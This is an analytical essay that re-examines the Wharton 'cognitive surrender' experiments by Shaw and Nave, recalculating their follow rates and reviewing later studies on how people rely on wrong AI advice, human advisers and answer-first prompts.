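In the Wharton experiments, Shaw and Nave inferred participants' thinking from their answers rather than observing it directly. Their rule applies only when a person consulted the chatbot and the chatbot was wrong. If the person gave the chatbot's answer, the trial counted as cognitive surrender. A different answer counted as cognitive offloading if it was right and as a failed override if it was wrong.

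Across the three studies, 73.2% of these trials counted as surrender, 19.7% as offloading and 7.1% as failed overrides. With pay and feedback, surrender fell to 57.9% and offloading rose to 37.1%.

The time-pressure results depend heavily on how one treats failed overrides, in which people reject the chatbot's answer but then get the puzzle wrong themselves. Shaw and Nave report that the 30-second limit favored surrender, with an odds ratio of 3.19 (95% confidence interval 1.03 to 9.88). But compared with ordinary conditions, the share of trials scored as surrender rose by only about four percentage points, to 80.0%. Offloading fell by about 12 points, to 6.2%, and failed overrides rose by about eight, to 13.8%. The odds ratio apparently compares surrender with offloading alone, so it rises when failed overrides replace offloading.

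The 80.0% also doesn't match Study 2, the only study with a time limit, in which people under the limit followed faulty advice on 72.3% of the trials where they consulted the AI. The two figures would agree if about one in ten of those trials ended without an answer and Shaw and Nave left them out when they later calculated the 80.0%.

### What counts as surrender

Suppose the chatbot tells Ana that the ball in the bat-and-ball puzzle costs ten cents. She could reach her own answer through several kinds of thinking, which the rule often scores the same.

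| What Ana does | Score | How she reached her answer |
|---|---|---|
| Pastes in the puzzle and copies the reply | Surrender | She let the chatbot answer for her |
| Thinks of ten cents herself, then asks the chatbot, which agrees | Surrender | She used her intuition and got a second opinion |
| Studies the chatbot's explanation, misses the flaw and accepts it | Surrender | She checked the answer, but badly |
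| Works out five cents, opens the chatbot out of curiosity and ignores it | Offloading | She solved the puzzle alone |
| Doubts the reply, tries the algebra and makes a mistake | Failed override | She thought for herself, unsuccessfully |

Surrender means accepting an answer with minimal scrutiny, so the definition covers someone who copies the chatbot's reply without further thought, but not someone who studies the explanation and finds it convincing. The chatbot's short explanations may well have persuaded some people who read them carefully.

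Rejecting advice is also an odd measure of offloading, because someone who discards the chatbot's answer has hardly used its help. Successful offloading should mostly happen when the chatbot is right, and the rule doesn't cover those trials. The 19.7% is therefore weak evidence of how often people offloaded.

The rule also gives strange results for ordinary tools. Suppose Ana works out which friends should pay for the wine, adds up their shares on a calculator with a faulty key, and reads out a wrong total. She has offloaded only the addition, which is Shaw and Nave's example of offloading. But by their scoring rule, she would count as having surrendered to the calculator.

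Following a wrong answer is also a commission error, one of the two signs of automation bias. It meets the stricter test that Jovchevski and colleagues proposed, because the puzzle contains everything a person needs to work out that ten cents is wrong. Shaw and Nave could have reported the same 73.2% as a rate of commission errors without changing the experiments.

In a critique written with help from the chatbot Claude, Jim Shimabukuro objects that Shaw and Nave never show that their theory predicts behavior that automation bias would not. Results from other studies support this objection. On the call with The Capitol Forum, Nave named two signs of surrender: people do worse with a wrong AI than with none, and they become more confident. Skitka's students also did worse than unaided students on the events where their aid failed, and the pathologists became more confident when they had an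 AI's estimate.

### Four out of five, or two out of five

Study 1 has enough figures for four rough calculations that Shaw and Nave do not make. The calculations show how much the chatbot changed people's answers, although each depends on some assumptions.

The first concerns the best-known result. The Next Web reported that participants accepted incorrect AI answers 80% of the time, without mentioning that this covers only the trials on which they had consulted the chatbot. Shaw included that condition when he gave the figure to PsyPost. People consulted the chatbot on 52.8% of faulty trials and followed it on 79.8% of those, so the share of all faulty trials on which they asked and then followed the wrong answer was

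0.528 × 0.798 ≈ 0.42.

If the published follow rate is a share of trials rather than an average of each person's own rate, people followed the chatbot's wrong answer about two times in five when the chatbot was available, and four times in five once they had asked it.

The 80% figure is relevant to someone who has already asked a chatbot and is reading its reply, while the 42% figure is more useful for predicting what happens when a company adds an optional chatbot to a website. Neither shows what people who ignored the chatbot would have done if its answer had appeared on their screens automatically. They might have been more skeptical of the chatbot than the people who used it, which may be why they didn't ask.

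### Wrong answers people would have given anyway

When the chatbot was wrong, it always gave the tempting wrong answer. Participants working alone got 54.2% of the puzzles wrong, presumably mostly by giving that same answer. So a participant whose wrong answer matched the chatbot's may not have gotten it from the chatbot.

The second calculation estimates how often the chatbot made the difference. On faulty trials, accuracy was 14.3 points lower than among people working alone. If a chatbot that nobody opens has no effect, that whole loss must come from the 52.8% of trials on which people opened it:

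14.3 / 0.528 ≈ 27 points per consulted trial.

Out of 100 trials where people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they followed it on about 80 and gave about 27 fewer correct answers than they would have given without it. On the other 53 or so of those 80, they would have been wrong anyway. So only about a third of the wrong answers that people followed represent a net change from right to wrong.

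The assumption about unopened chatbots seems reasonable. On accurate trials, people opened the chatbot and followed its correct answer 50.4% of the time (0.544 × 0.927). Overall accuracy on these trials was 71.0%, so the remaining 20.6 points must come from the 45.6% of trials on which people didn't open the chatbot. People therefore solved about 45% of the puzzles they tried without opening it, almost the same as the 45.8% among people who had no chatbot. The equivalent figure for faulty trials is about 50%, if people who rejected wrong advice in Study 1 found the right answer as often as those in the pooled data.

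The net change of 27 people in every 100 may understate how many the chatbot misled. Seeing a bad explanation may have prompted a few people to find the right answer when they would otherwise have written "ten cents", which would have partly offset the errors the chatbot caused.

By the same method, good advice appears to have had a larger effect. The 25.2-point gain on trials where the AI was accurate comes to about 46 points per trial in which people consulted it, so roughly half of the right answers that people followed replaced an answer that would have been wrong.

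More than a third of the followers may have surrendered, because someone who would have written "ten cents" unaided can still have copied it from the chatbot without thinking. But giving the same answer as the chatbot is not evidence that it displaced their reasoning, since they might not have reasoned much without it either. Researchers could reduce the overlap between the chatbot's errors and people's own by planting a wrong answer that hardly anyone would think of, such as 30 cents for the ball. People might reject such an answer more easily, and comparing the two kinds of error would show how much the follow rate depends on the chatbot agreeing with intuition.

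### Whether the chatbot helped overall

The third calculation shows that people in Study 1 did better on average with the chatbot, even though it was wrong about half the time. They scored 71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. With equal numbers of right and wrong chatbot answers, that averages about 51%, compared with 45.8% for people working alone. After reading the paper, the host of the Capitol Forum call concluded that people are "dumber" when they use AI, but Nave was wary of the word.

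The break-even point is the share of puzzles *p* that the chatbot would have to get right for people to do as well with it as without it:

71.0*p* + 31.5(1 − *p*) = 45.8, so *p* = 14.3 / 39.5 ≈ 0.36.

A chatbot that was right on more than about 36% of the puzzles would therefore have raised the average score. That threshold is lower than people's own accuracy because they caught some of the chatbot's mistakes. If they had copied every answer they asked for, the chatbot would have needed to be roughly as accurate as they were.

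This calculation assumes that people would have consulted and followed a worse chatbot just as often, which is plausible only while they don't notice how bad it is. It also assumes that the chatbot's mistakes are spread evenly over the puzzles, as they were in the experiment. Real mistakes may cluster on hard questions, which people would often get wrong by themselves, so following the chatbot would replace fewer correct answers with wrong ones.

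The chatbot was less useful to people who did well without it, which makes sense because it was right half the time. In Study 3, participants who received pay and feedback solved 64.2% of the puzzles alone and 63.3% with the chatbot. The same formula gives a rough break-even point of 53%.

### How much confidence was justified

The fourth calculation compares confidence with accuracy. In Study 1, confidence was 11.7 points higher with access to the chatbot, but average accuracy was only about 5.5 points higher. If one reads a confidence rating as the percentage of puzzles a person expects to have solved, better results justified slightly less than half of the extra confidence. People working alone were already overconfident by 19.5 points (65.3 for confidence, 45.8 for accuracy), and the chatbot widened the gap to nearly 26.

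That reading is uncertain because participants rated their overall confidence rather than predicting a score. They also could not have known that the researchers had rigged half the chatbot's answers. If the chatbot had been right about two-thirds of the time, accuracy would have risen by 11.7 points, as much as confidence did. If it had always been right, accuracy would have risen by 25.2 points. Anyone who expected ChatGPT to handle school arithmetic well therefore had good reason to feel more confident. Their confidence was too high for the rigged chatbot, but it may have been reasonable, or even too low, for the one they thought they were using.

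### People who chose to ask

Participants decided for themselves how often to use the chatbot, so differences between frequent and infrequent users may not be causal. In Study 2, without a time limit, regular users scored 31 points lower when the chatbot was wrong than people who hardly used it. Regular use may not explain the whole gap, because those who asked often may have found the puzzles harder, cared less about them or wanted to finish sooner. Shaw and Nave also found that regular users trusted AI more (averaging 4.44, compared with 3.45 for the others) and scored slightly lower on need for cognition (3.36 compared with 3.57).

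Even those comparisons look more precise than they are. The study had only 485 people, and the degrees of freedom in a statistical test normally cannot exceed the number of people, but these tests have more than 2,000. The analysis seems to have counted each person once for every puzzle. If this were corrected, the difference in trust would still hold, but the difference in need for cognition would be much less certain.

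Another problem is that arithmetic partly explains why accuracy depends more on the chatbot's answers the more often people consult it. The chatbot can affect someone's score only on the puzzles where they open it. The gap in accuracy between accurate and faulty trials would therefore grow somewhat with use even if heavy and light users treated each answer the same way.

In Study 3, the chatbot's mistakes may also have affected who became a regular user. A participant who followed a wrong answer, learned at once that it was wrong, and stopped asking would count as a light user. The regular users would then include more people who happened to get good answers early, or who were slow to learn from bad ones.

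Researchers can avoid most of these problems by randomizing how easy the chatbot is to use. The Behavioural Insights Team's *How can LLMs reduce our own biases* (2025) describes an experiment in which some participants answered questions without a chatbot, others could open one beneath each question, and others saw its first answer by default. If people who see the answer by default rely on the chatbot more and also score differently, their personalities can't explain the difference, because chance decided which version they got.

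### Other reasons for following a wrong answer

Surrender is only one explanation for the follow rates. Some participants may have reasonably judged that ChatGPT is good at short arithmetic problems and that checking its answers wasn't worth the effort. Others may have trusted the researchers, since people don't usually expect a university to give them a faulty tool. Unpaid participants in particular may have just wanted to finish the survey, and might have followed a human adviser as readily.

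What the puzzles measure is also open to dispute. The philosopher Neil Levy argues in *What does the CRT measure?* (2022) that poor performance on the test may result from rational processes. If so, people who give the tempting answer without a chatbot are not necessarily careless, and copying that answer from a chatbot is even weaker evidence of carelessness.

Shaw and Nave anticipate part of this criticism. They think the feedback in Study 3 should have weakened any simple rule of trusting AI because it is usually right, so such a rule does not seem to explain why people kept following so many wrong answers.

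But a few mistakes shouldn't necessarily change a reasonable person's mind. Suppose Ana has checked 20 of a chatbot's answers and found 18 of them right. She then copies its answers on six puzzles and learns that three were wrong. The chatbot's record is now 21 right out of 26, or 81%, which is still better than the 64.2% that paid participants managed alone. She could go on trusting it for the same reason as before, unless she decided it was unusually bad at this kind of puzzle.

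Paid participants followed 92.2% of the chatbot's right answers but only 57.7% of its wrong ones, which is the stronger evidence against blanket trust. People who trusted every answer equally would have followed both at about the same rate, so many participants must have checked the answers or already known the solution. The gap between the two rates is evidence of scrutiny, which is the opposite of surrender. Some of those who kept following wrong answers may have surrendered, but others may have relied on the chatbot's past record, or checked and missed the mistake.

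The existing data might allow a better test. Because the chatbot's mistakes were random, some participants encountered several in the first few puzzles and others encountered hardly any. If people follow the chatbot because they trust its accuracy, those who have just seen it fail repeatedly should be less likely to follow its next answer. Shaw and Nave don't report this comparison in the paper's main text.

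### Planted errors and newer models

The chatbot in the experiments gave wrong answers because Shaw and Nave had instructed it to. Its 50% error rate therefore doesn't measure the accuracy of GPT-4o or of the much stronger models available now, which rarely miss this kind of puzzle unless instructed to. The experiments measured how people respond to a wrong answer, however often one occurs.

If people treated an accurate chatbot the same way, surrender would seldom lead them to a wrong answer on such puzzles. The figures from Study 1 imply that people using a chatbot that was right 99% of the time would answer about 70.6% of puzzles correctly on average. They would adopt a wrong answer from it on about 0.4% of puzzles, compared with about 21% in the experiment.

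But they probably would not treat it the same way. People who rarely see a mistake have less reason to look for one, and the more experienced airline pilots were more likely to miss problems that their automation failed to report. So people might follow a good model's rare mistakes more than 80% of the time. Those mistakes may also be harder to find. Anyone can check the price of a ball in a few seconds, but someone who asks about a clause in an employment contract may not know how to start checking the answer. On the other hand, the planted answers were chosen because they matched people's first intuition, and a wrong answer about a contract may not. The experiments can't show which of these differences matters more.

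The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter about AI, argues that people mistake surrender for offloading because AI is usually right, so they convince themselves that they are being careful. Researchers have a similar problem, since they cannot tell from a correct answer whether anyone checked it. As models improve, researchers will also find fewer natural mistakes to which they can apply Shaw and Nave's scoring rule. They can keep planting errors or measure scrutiny more directly.

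### Measures that would separate the three ideas

Researchers could ask for an answer before the advice appears, as Rosbach and colleagues did with the pathologists. They could then see whether the chatbot's advice led someone to abandon a right answer, confirmed a wrong one, or supplied an answer the person didn't have. But asking people to answer first also makes them think. Shaw recommended this to PsyPost as a way for users to protect their own reasoning, so a study that always did it might prevent the behavior it was meant to measure. Asking on only a few randomly chosen puzzles would reduce the problem.

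Measuring timing would interfere less. A survey page can record how long a person looks at a puzzle before opening the chatbot, and how long they wait between its reply and their own answer. Someone who pastes in the puzzle after one second has hardly read it, so timing would help distinguish autopilot from surrender. The puzzles provoke an intuition only in people who read them, so Shimabukuro's argument that this intuition kept the experiments from capturing autopilot at all doesn't apply to people who don't. Timing is still an imperfect guide, because a long pause may mean that the person was checking the answer or was distracted, and an able person can check ten cents against the puzzle almost instantly.

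Researchers could also examine what people typed, as Shaw recommended to PsyPost. Pasting in the whole puzzle and copying the reply looks like surrender. Asking the chatbot to solve 2*x* + 1.00 = 1.10 looks like offloading, because the person has already set up the problem. A follow-up such as "are you sure?" shows at least some doubt. This would be a much better way to count offloading than checking whether someone rejected a wrong answer, and it would also work on trials where the chatbot was right.

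Asking people for their reasons would test the prediction that those who surrender give shorter justifications. But length is a crude measure, because a correct explanation of the bat-and-ball puzzle fits in one line, and anyone can paste in the chatbot's explanation. Taking the chatbot away and changing the numbers might be a better test. If the bat and ball cost $2.30 together and the bat costs $2 more than the ball, someone who understood the first solution should be able to work out that the ball costs 15 cents.

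Having people think aloud would give the most detail about how they reached an answer. But what they say takes a long time to analyze, and they may take more care when they know a researcher is listening, so the method would probably work best with a small group alongside a larger experiment.

Shaw and Nave's puzzles did not measure how people decide whether they know enough to answer. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people’s willingness to say “I don’t know”*, let participants decline difficult questions and found that access to AI nearly eliminated their willingness to do so. A person who would otherwise have admitted ignorance has not given up a line of reasoning, but they have let the chatbot's advice settle whether they know enough to answer.

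Shaw and Nave may already have some of the necessary data. They mention response times as an outcome in their methods, although they report no results for them in the main text. The chatbot was part of the survey page, so the software could have saved the conversations, but the main text contains no analysis of what people asked. Their description of what is on the Open Science Framework, a public research archive, includes full materials, preregistrations and codebooks but doesn't mention chat transcripts.

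These measures would separate offloading from surrender more easily than surrender from automation bias. If Ana pastes in a puzzle, copies the reply within two seconds and can't explain it, she plainly hasn't used the chatbot to assist her own reasoning. But she has also relied on automated advice without checking it, which fits automation bias too. Ana contrasts most clearly with someone who works out five cents, sees the chatbot's ten, and changes her answer because she assumes the chatbot is more likely to be right. That person shows automation bias in its strong form, but she first worked out an answer of her own.

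## Later experiments with wrong AI answers, human advisers and prompts to think first

Shaw and Nave scored every puzzle as right or wrong, but in everyday life people can also say that they don't know. Marcoccia and colleagues tested whether AI advice makes people less willing to say so. In five experiments with 3,132 people, they asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of the turtle in the animated *Momo*. Participants could decline any question, and some could consult a language model, Step 3.5 Flash. The researchers had picked details that online text seldom mentions, and the model got nearly all the questions wrong.

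In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while people who could consult it declined 6%. The model failed to reply to about one request in ten, so the researchers repeated the experiment with stored wrong answers. This time people without AI declined 44% and people who could consult it declined 3%. In Studies 2 to 4, some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and neither gained nor lost money by declining. In Studies 2 and 3 people chose whether to ask the AI, and in Study 4 its answer appeared beside every question.

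| Percentage of questions | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Right, no AI | Right, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2, no money at stake | 17 | 1 | 28 | 10 |
| Study 2, money at stake | 21 | 2 | 33 | 17 |
| Study 3, no money at stake | 32 | 2 | 28 | 11 |
| Study 3, money at stake | 41 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| Study 4, no money at stake | 35 | 1 | 27 | 7 |
| Study 4, money at stake | 39 | 7 | 27 | 14 |

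Study 2 also measured confidence on a scale from 0 to 100. When no money was at stake, confidence averaged 29.6 without AI and 75.9 with AI.

The unpaid groups had little reason to decline, because a wrong answer cost them nothing and copying the AI was at least as good as leaving a blank. With money at stake, answering pays only if the answer is more likely to be right than wrong. In Study 2, people without AI got 33% of these questions right and about 46% wrong, losing an average of 1.3 cents per question. People with AI got 17% right and about 81% wrong, losing 6.4 cents per question, so both groups would have done better by declining every question.

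Marcoccia and colleagues argue that people can't have been sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, because the advice was usually wrong. But participants had little way of knowing that. Someone who thinks a chatbot is right 70% of the time should give its answer even with money at stake. The fall in accuracy is better evidence that advice displaced people's own thinking, because many of them must have given up answers that would have been right. Some of those answers were probably lucky guesses, since the researchers accepted green, brown or blue for the turtle, and simply "a car" for a character's vehicle.

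Money made people ask the AI less often (in Study 2, on an average of 4.93 of the six questions instead of 5.44) and raised accuracy among people with AI by five to seven percentage points. The researchers had expected AI to weaken the effect of money on declining, but found no sign that it did. Shaw and Nave had combined pay with feedback, so they couldn't tell whether pay alone reduces reliance on wrong advice. In these results it seems to, at least a little.

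The main limitation is that the AI was almost always wrong. Nobody knows whether people would stop saying "I don't know" to the same extent with an AI that was usually right. If they did, most of their extra answers would be correct. When the researchers asked three leading models the same questions in July 2026, all three got the vehicle question wrong but often answered the others correctly.

### Learning that an AI is unreliable

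No other team appears to have published a direct replication of the Wharton experiments, with the same reworded puzzles, an optional chatbot and randomly planted errors, so the follow rates still come from one team. The closest later work is probably *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), which varied feedback separately.

Participants answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and facts, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5, which the researchers had instructed to argue as persuasively as possible for an assigned answer. In the first four discussions, the AI argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant.

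In the first two experiments, the fifth question was one the participant had felt unsure about. In the third, it was the one they had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), so the AI was always wrong. Some participants in the third experiment had no conversation and saw only a one-line message giving the AI's answer without reasons.

| Percentage who switched to the AI's answer on the fifth question | AI right on the first four | AI wrong on the first four |
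|---|---|---|
| Unsure, with feedback (Experiment 1) | 95 | 61 |
| Unsure, no feedback (Experiment 2) | 90 | 89 |
| Confident and correct, with feedback (Experiment 3) | 67 | 21 |
| Confident and correct, no feedback (Experiment 3) | 38 | 48 |
| One-line message, with feedback (Experiment 3) | 25 | 6 |
| One-line message, no feedback (Experiment 3) | 19 | 16 |

Without feedback, an AI that had been wrong four times in a row persuaded people about as often as one that had always been right (38% versus 48%, a gap that could easily be due to chance). In Experiment 2, people later rated the always-wrong AI as making more incorrect statements than the always-right one, but they hadn't acted on that difference. With feedback, people mostly started out trusting the AI and lost that trust when they saw it fail.

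Feedback also had a drawback. In Experiment 3, after an AI had been right four times, two-thirds of people who had seen its record gave up a correct answer when it disagreed, compared with 38% of those who had not seen it. This fits the worry that people will be least prepared for the rare mistakes of a good model.

Most of this is better described as persuasion than as surrender. In the first experiment, people and the AI exchanged about six messages per question, and a person who reads an argument, replies to it and then changes their mind has given it more than minimal scrutiny. The one-line message is closer to surrender because it gave people nothing to evaluate, but only 17% of people adopted its answer overall. However, the people who saw it already had a confident answer of their own, whereas many of the Wharton participants may have opened the chatbot before they had one.

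### Whether people would follow a person as readily

Bergamaschi Ganapini, Chiriatti and colleagues (2026), in *Before You Think*, predict that Shaw and Nave's results would probably replicate if a confident human adviser gave the same answers as the chatbot. Nobody seems to have run that experiment. If people followed the human just as often, surrender to AI would look like one case of a general habit of trusting confident sources. If they followed the AI more often, the difference would have to come from how people see AI, since the advice was identical. Chatbots may also have more influence because they write better advice, so researchers need to compare the same advice labelled as AI or human, and also compare real chatbots with real human advisers.

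Jones and colleagues compared AI and human advisers in their fourth experiment, with 263 decision-makers who all received feedback. The adviser was either GPT-5 or another participant, and the researchers told people only that they were talking to "an advisor". Overall, people ended up with the AI's assigned answer 83% of the time and the human's 65% of the time, including on questions where the adviser agreed with them from the start. When the adviser disagreed with them on the first question, people switched to the AI's answer 83% of the time and the human's 50% of the time.

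A good record made the AI more persuasive but had no clear effect for human advisers. On the last question, the AI persuaded 90% of people if it had been right on all the earlier questions and 55% if it had been right on half. Human advisers with the same records persuaded 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance.

The comparison was uneven because the human advisers came from the same pool as the people they advised and often had to defend an answer they had not chosen. They also wrote much less, with a typical message of 56 characters against the AI's 237. About half the people with a human adviser mistakenly thought they were talking to an AI, and they changed their minds about as often as those who realized their adviser was human. The AI's advantage therefore seems to come more from what it wrote than from people believing it was an AI.

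Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, compared labels directly. They showed people sets of 12 faces for half a second and asked whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half the sets were more sad, but a first group of 50 people chose "more sad" 53% of the time. An image-recognition program trained on their answers exaggerated this bias, choosing "more sad" 65% of the time.

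New participants then judged 300 sets of faces. After each judgment they saw the program's answer and could change their own, which they did on about 33% of the trials where the two disagreed. Their first judgments, made before they saw the program's answer to each set, also shifted, from 49.9% "more sad" before the program was introduced to 61.4% in the last block of trials. People who saw other people's answers instead showed no such increase, but those answers were less biased than the program's, at about 55% "more sad".

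Glickman and Sharot ran a fairer test with two further groups by swapping the labels. People who saw the program's answers labeled as a human's became more biased, though less so than people who knew the answers came from an AI. People who saw human answers labeled as an AI's also became somewhat more biased, so both the content and the label apparently mattered. However, the human in this experiment was an ordinary participant, and people might have learned as much from an expert. Glickman and Sharot also note that learning from an AI can be rational if people believe the AI is better at the task.

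The gradual change in first judgments also differs from what Shaw and Nave measured. It resembles the slow shift in intuition they list among their hybrid routes, and it could happen to someone who carefully considers every answer.

Other comparisons show no consistent advantage for the AI label. In the trust game by Klingbeil and colleagues, the AI label had a large effect and the expert label had no significant effect. But *Trusting the AI rather than the expert?* (Wunderlich, Reis and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which most people were skeptical of AI advice and judged an AI's mistakes more harshly than a person's, as well as situations in which people preferred an algorithm's judgment. In *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026), people rated AI-written advice higher when it was labeled as an expert's than when it had no label, although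 the ratings don't show whether anyone would have followed it.

*Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) found that people preferred AI advice in 27.4% of ethical dilemmas when asked before reading any. After reading the advice, with its sources named, they preferred the AI's in 46.8%. People may be more reluctant to consult an AI about ethics than about arithmetic, but that reluctance evidently weakens once they read its advice.

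The choice of statistic can change whether AI or a human expert appears to sway people more. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) measures how far people moved their forecasts toward each source's advice. Pooling all the rounds gives a company's AI a weight of 0.65 and a human expert 0.55, but this method counts rounds more heavily when the advice was far from the person's first forecast. Averaging each person's movements instead gives the AI 0.38 and the expert 0.44.

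Liking AI advice is also different from following it. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants decided how much of £97 to give to charity after talking to an AI, talking to a person, or getting no advice. Donations did not differ between the three groups, despite the preference for AI. The AI and human advisers also suggested nearly the same amount, £36.70 and £35.90 respectively. When asked directly, the same model gave away the whole £97 every time, so in conversation it seems to have adapted to the person it was advising.

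Together, these experiments give only weak support to the idea that people especially trust anything labeled AI. There is better evidence that chatbots persuade people by producing long, fluent arguments on almost any subject. The problem would still be partly specific to AI in practice, because few people have a human adviser who can explain any puzzle within seconds. Researchers could test whether the AI label itself contributes to cognitive surrender by rerunning the Wharton puzzles with identical replies labeled as coming from a chatbot, a mathematics teacher or another participant.

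### Answering before seeing the advice

If people follow wrong advice because they never start thinking, making them think first should help. Researchers call this cognitive forcing, meaning any step that interrupts the quick acceptance of an answer. Doctors and pilots used versions of it, such as checklists and a pause to consider a second diagnosis, long before chatbots. In 2021, Buçinca and colleagues applied it to AI advice about nutrition. Taken together, several forms of forcing reduced reliance on wrong advice compared with showing explanations alongside it. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues point out in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (2026) that it is hard to tell which form worked because the results were combined. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) recounts that the forms that reduced reliance most were often the ones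 people found frustrating or cumbersome.

The clearest recent success is *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026), an experiment with 240 trainee teachers in China. For each of 12 classroom scenarios, the trainees chose one of four teaching plans and one of four reasons for it. One scenario described a student who rarely spoke in class but took notes and finished the work. The misleading advice was to call on students at random, on the grounds that the student's silence showed a lack of engagement. Each trainee with AI received six misleading recommendations and six that matched an expert panel's choice.

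| Percentage of scenarios | Answered first, then saw the advice | Saw the advice first |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading advice: copied both plan and reason | 25.8 | 46.8 |
| Misleading advice: both plan and reason right | 53.5 | 37.3 |
| Good advice: both plan and reason right | 65.2 | 66.2 |

Answering first nearly halved the rate at which trainees copied misleading advice in full. When the advice was misleading, trainees who saw it first did worse than a third group with no AI, while those who answered first did about as well as that group. Doing worse with a wrong AI than with none is one of Nave's two signs of surrender, and answering first seems to have removed that sign here. Yan had also asked the advice-first trainees to reread the scenario and reconsider, but this evidently worked much less well than answering first.

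The effect of answering first is less certain when the advice was right. The two groups did almost equally well in that case, but Yan did not design the experiment to show that they were equivalent. The confidence interval includes success rates with good advice as low as roughly 54% among those who answered first.

Kokje and colleagues found a more even trade-off. Their participants judged whether two photographs showed the same man, with help from a face-recognition system that was right 92.5% of the time. In one experiment, 80 people either saw the system's answer with every pair or could ask for it. When advice was optional, they asked for it on about 27% of trials and followed it more often when they had asked. Making advice optional did not change overall accuracy. The researchers suggest that people ask when they are unsure, which could also be true of the Wharton participants and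 would help to explain why they followed the chatbot so often.

In another experiment, 86 people first decided alone and saw the system's answer only if it disagreed with theirs. They kept their answer about 84% of the time when they were right and the system was wrong, but also about 41% of the time when they were wrong and the system was right. They were more confident when rejecting bad advice than when accepting good advice, so committing to an answer first may have made them skeptical of the system's advice whether it was right or wrong. Their accuracy averaged 93.2%, not significantly better than when they saw the system's answer from the start.

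That procedure also misses cases where the person and the AI make the same mistake, because they agree and nothing prompts the person to look again. This happened in about 2% of all decisions, enough that people shared the system's mistakes slightly more often than when they saw its answer from the start. The problem would be much worse with the Wharton puzzles, where the planted errors matched people's intuition. If Ana first wrote that the ball costs ten cents and the chatbot then agreed, answering first would only make her more confident in the wrong answer.

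Some attempts to make people think more carefully about AI advice have failed. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on defending users against manipulative chatbots, describes an experiment in which 373 people judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. Three kinds of cognitive forcing failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people low in need for cognition. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), questions about the AI's suggestions led people to think more critically, but they still tended to follow the suggestions that were wrong. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, all the participants answered every question before talking to the AI, and it still changed many of their minds. A first answer seems to help most when it is right and the person has a reason for it to compare with the AI's.

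Answering first also takes away much of an AI's appeal, which is that it saves people work. The rule for accepting AI advice in *When Thinking Pays Off* shows why this might change behavior even among people who were already choosing sensibly. In the earlier example, a chatbot that was right 70% of the time was good enough for Ana because it saved her the arithmetic. Once she has done the arithmetic, the chatbot can't save her any effort, so she should prefer its answer only if it is right at least 80% of the time, as often as she is. She becomes harder to mislead, but she has to do the arithmetic for every bill, including those the chatbot would have split correctly.

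## Evidence from classrooms, workplaces and surveys

The Wharton participants used a chatbot for one session, on puzzles that mattered little to them. Students and employees use AI for months, on work that affects their grades and jobs, but researchers seldom know what answers the AI gave or whether the users checked them. Records of what people did can cover far more people than any experiment, but contain little about their thinking. In surveys and group discussions, researchers can ask about thinking directly, but the answers depend on people noticing what they did and being willing to describe it.

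### Less time on word problems

The largest set of records comes from ALEKS, an online mathematics program owned by the publisher McGraw Hill. *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, which appeared in May 2026, covers 3.2 million single-topic learning sessions between 2015 and 2025. The researchers could not see whether students used AI, so they compared two kinds of problem. Students can paste a word problem into a chatbot and copy back the answer within seconds, but a graph problem is harder to hand over because they must read a plot and move parts of it on the screen. If students began using AI after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, the time they spent on word problems should have started to fall relative to the time they spent on graph problems.

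They did, and the gap grew every quarter. Among college students, the average logarithm of study time on word problems fell by 0.0284 per quarter relative to graph problems. Over eleven quarters, that comes to

*e*^(−0.0284 × 11) − 1 ≈ −0.27,

or a fall of about 27%. The fall was 31% among high school students and 9% among middle school students, and there was no detectable change in fifth grade. The researchers suggest that older students work with less oversight and have easier access to AI. An existing trend can't explain the fall, because before ChatGPT the older students had been getting slightly slower at word problems.

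The researchers also compared supervised and unsupervised students on a separate test that colleges use to place new students in mathematics courses. Time on word problems fell by 11.6% relative to graph problems among students who took the test unsupervised, but did not change among those supervised in a testing center, so students had not simply become faster readers or better at algebra. The researchers had no such comparison for the study sessions behind the 27% figure.

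The placement test also measured learning. Supervised tests provided 6,698 answers to questions that the software had assigned at random. In these tests, the odds of solving a word problem fell by 25% relative to graph problems over the eleven quarters, equivalent to a drop from 50% of students solving a problem to about 43%. In unsupervised tests, the odds rose by 85%, equivalent to a rise from 50% to about 65%.

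The evidence for the decline in learning is weaker than the evidence for the fall in study time. The confidence interval for the decline in learning runs from a 2% to a 44% fall in the odds. When the researchers randomly shuffled which questions counted as word problems, they got an effect at least as large as the original 5.6% of the time. Four of the five researchers also work for McGraw Hill, and the fifth had been an intern there.

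They argue that only AI can explain why scores fell on supervised tests and rose on unsupervised ones. But the two changes could have different causes. Students using AI during unsupervised tests would explain the rise. The fall could be due to something else that makes word problems harder, such as weaker reading, although it would have had to begin at about the time ChatGPT appeared. A randomized trial makes AI the more likely cause. In the trial, published in 2025 and described in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Bastani and colleagues gave some of about 1,000 high school students unrestricted access to GPT-4 while they practiced mathematics. Those students did 48% better during practice than students without AI, but 17% worse on an exam that everyone took without it.

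### Whether the pattern is a signature of surrender

The researchers call this pattern "the behavioral signature" of surrender in a whole population because it is concentrated in problems that are easy to paste into an AI tool, disappears under supervision, and is strongest among students who work independently. These features are good evidence that students used AI, but they don't show how the students used it.

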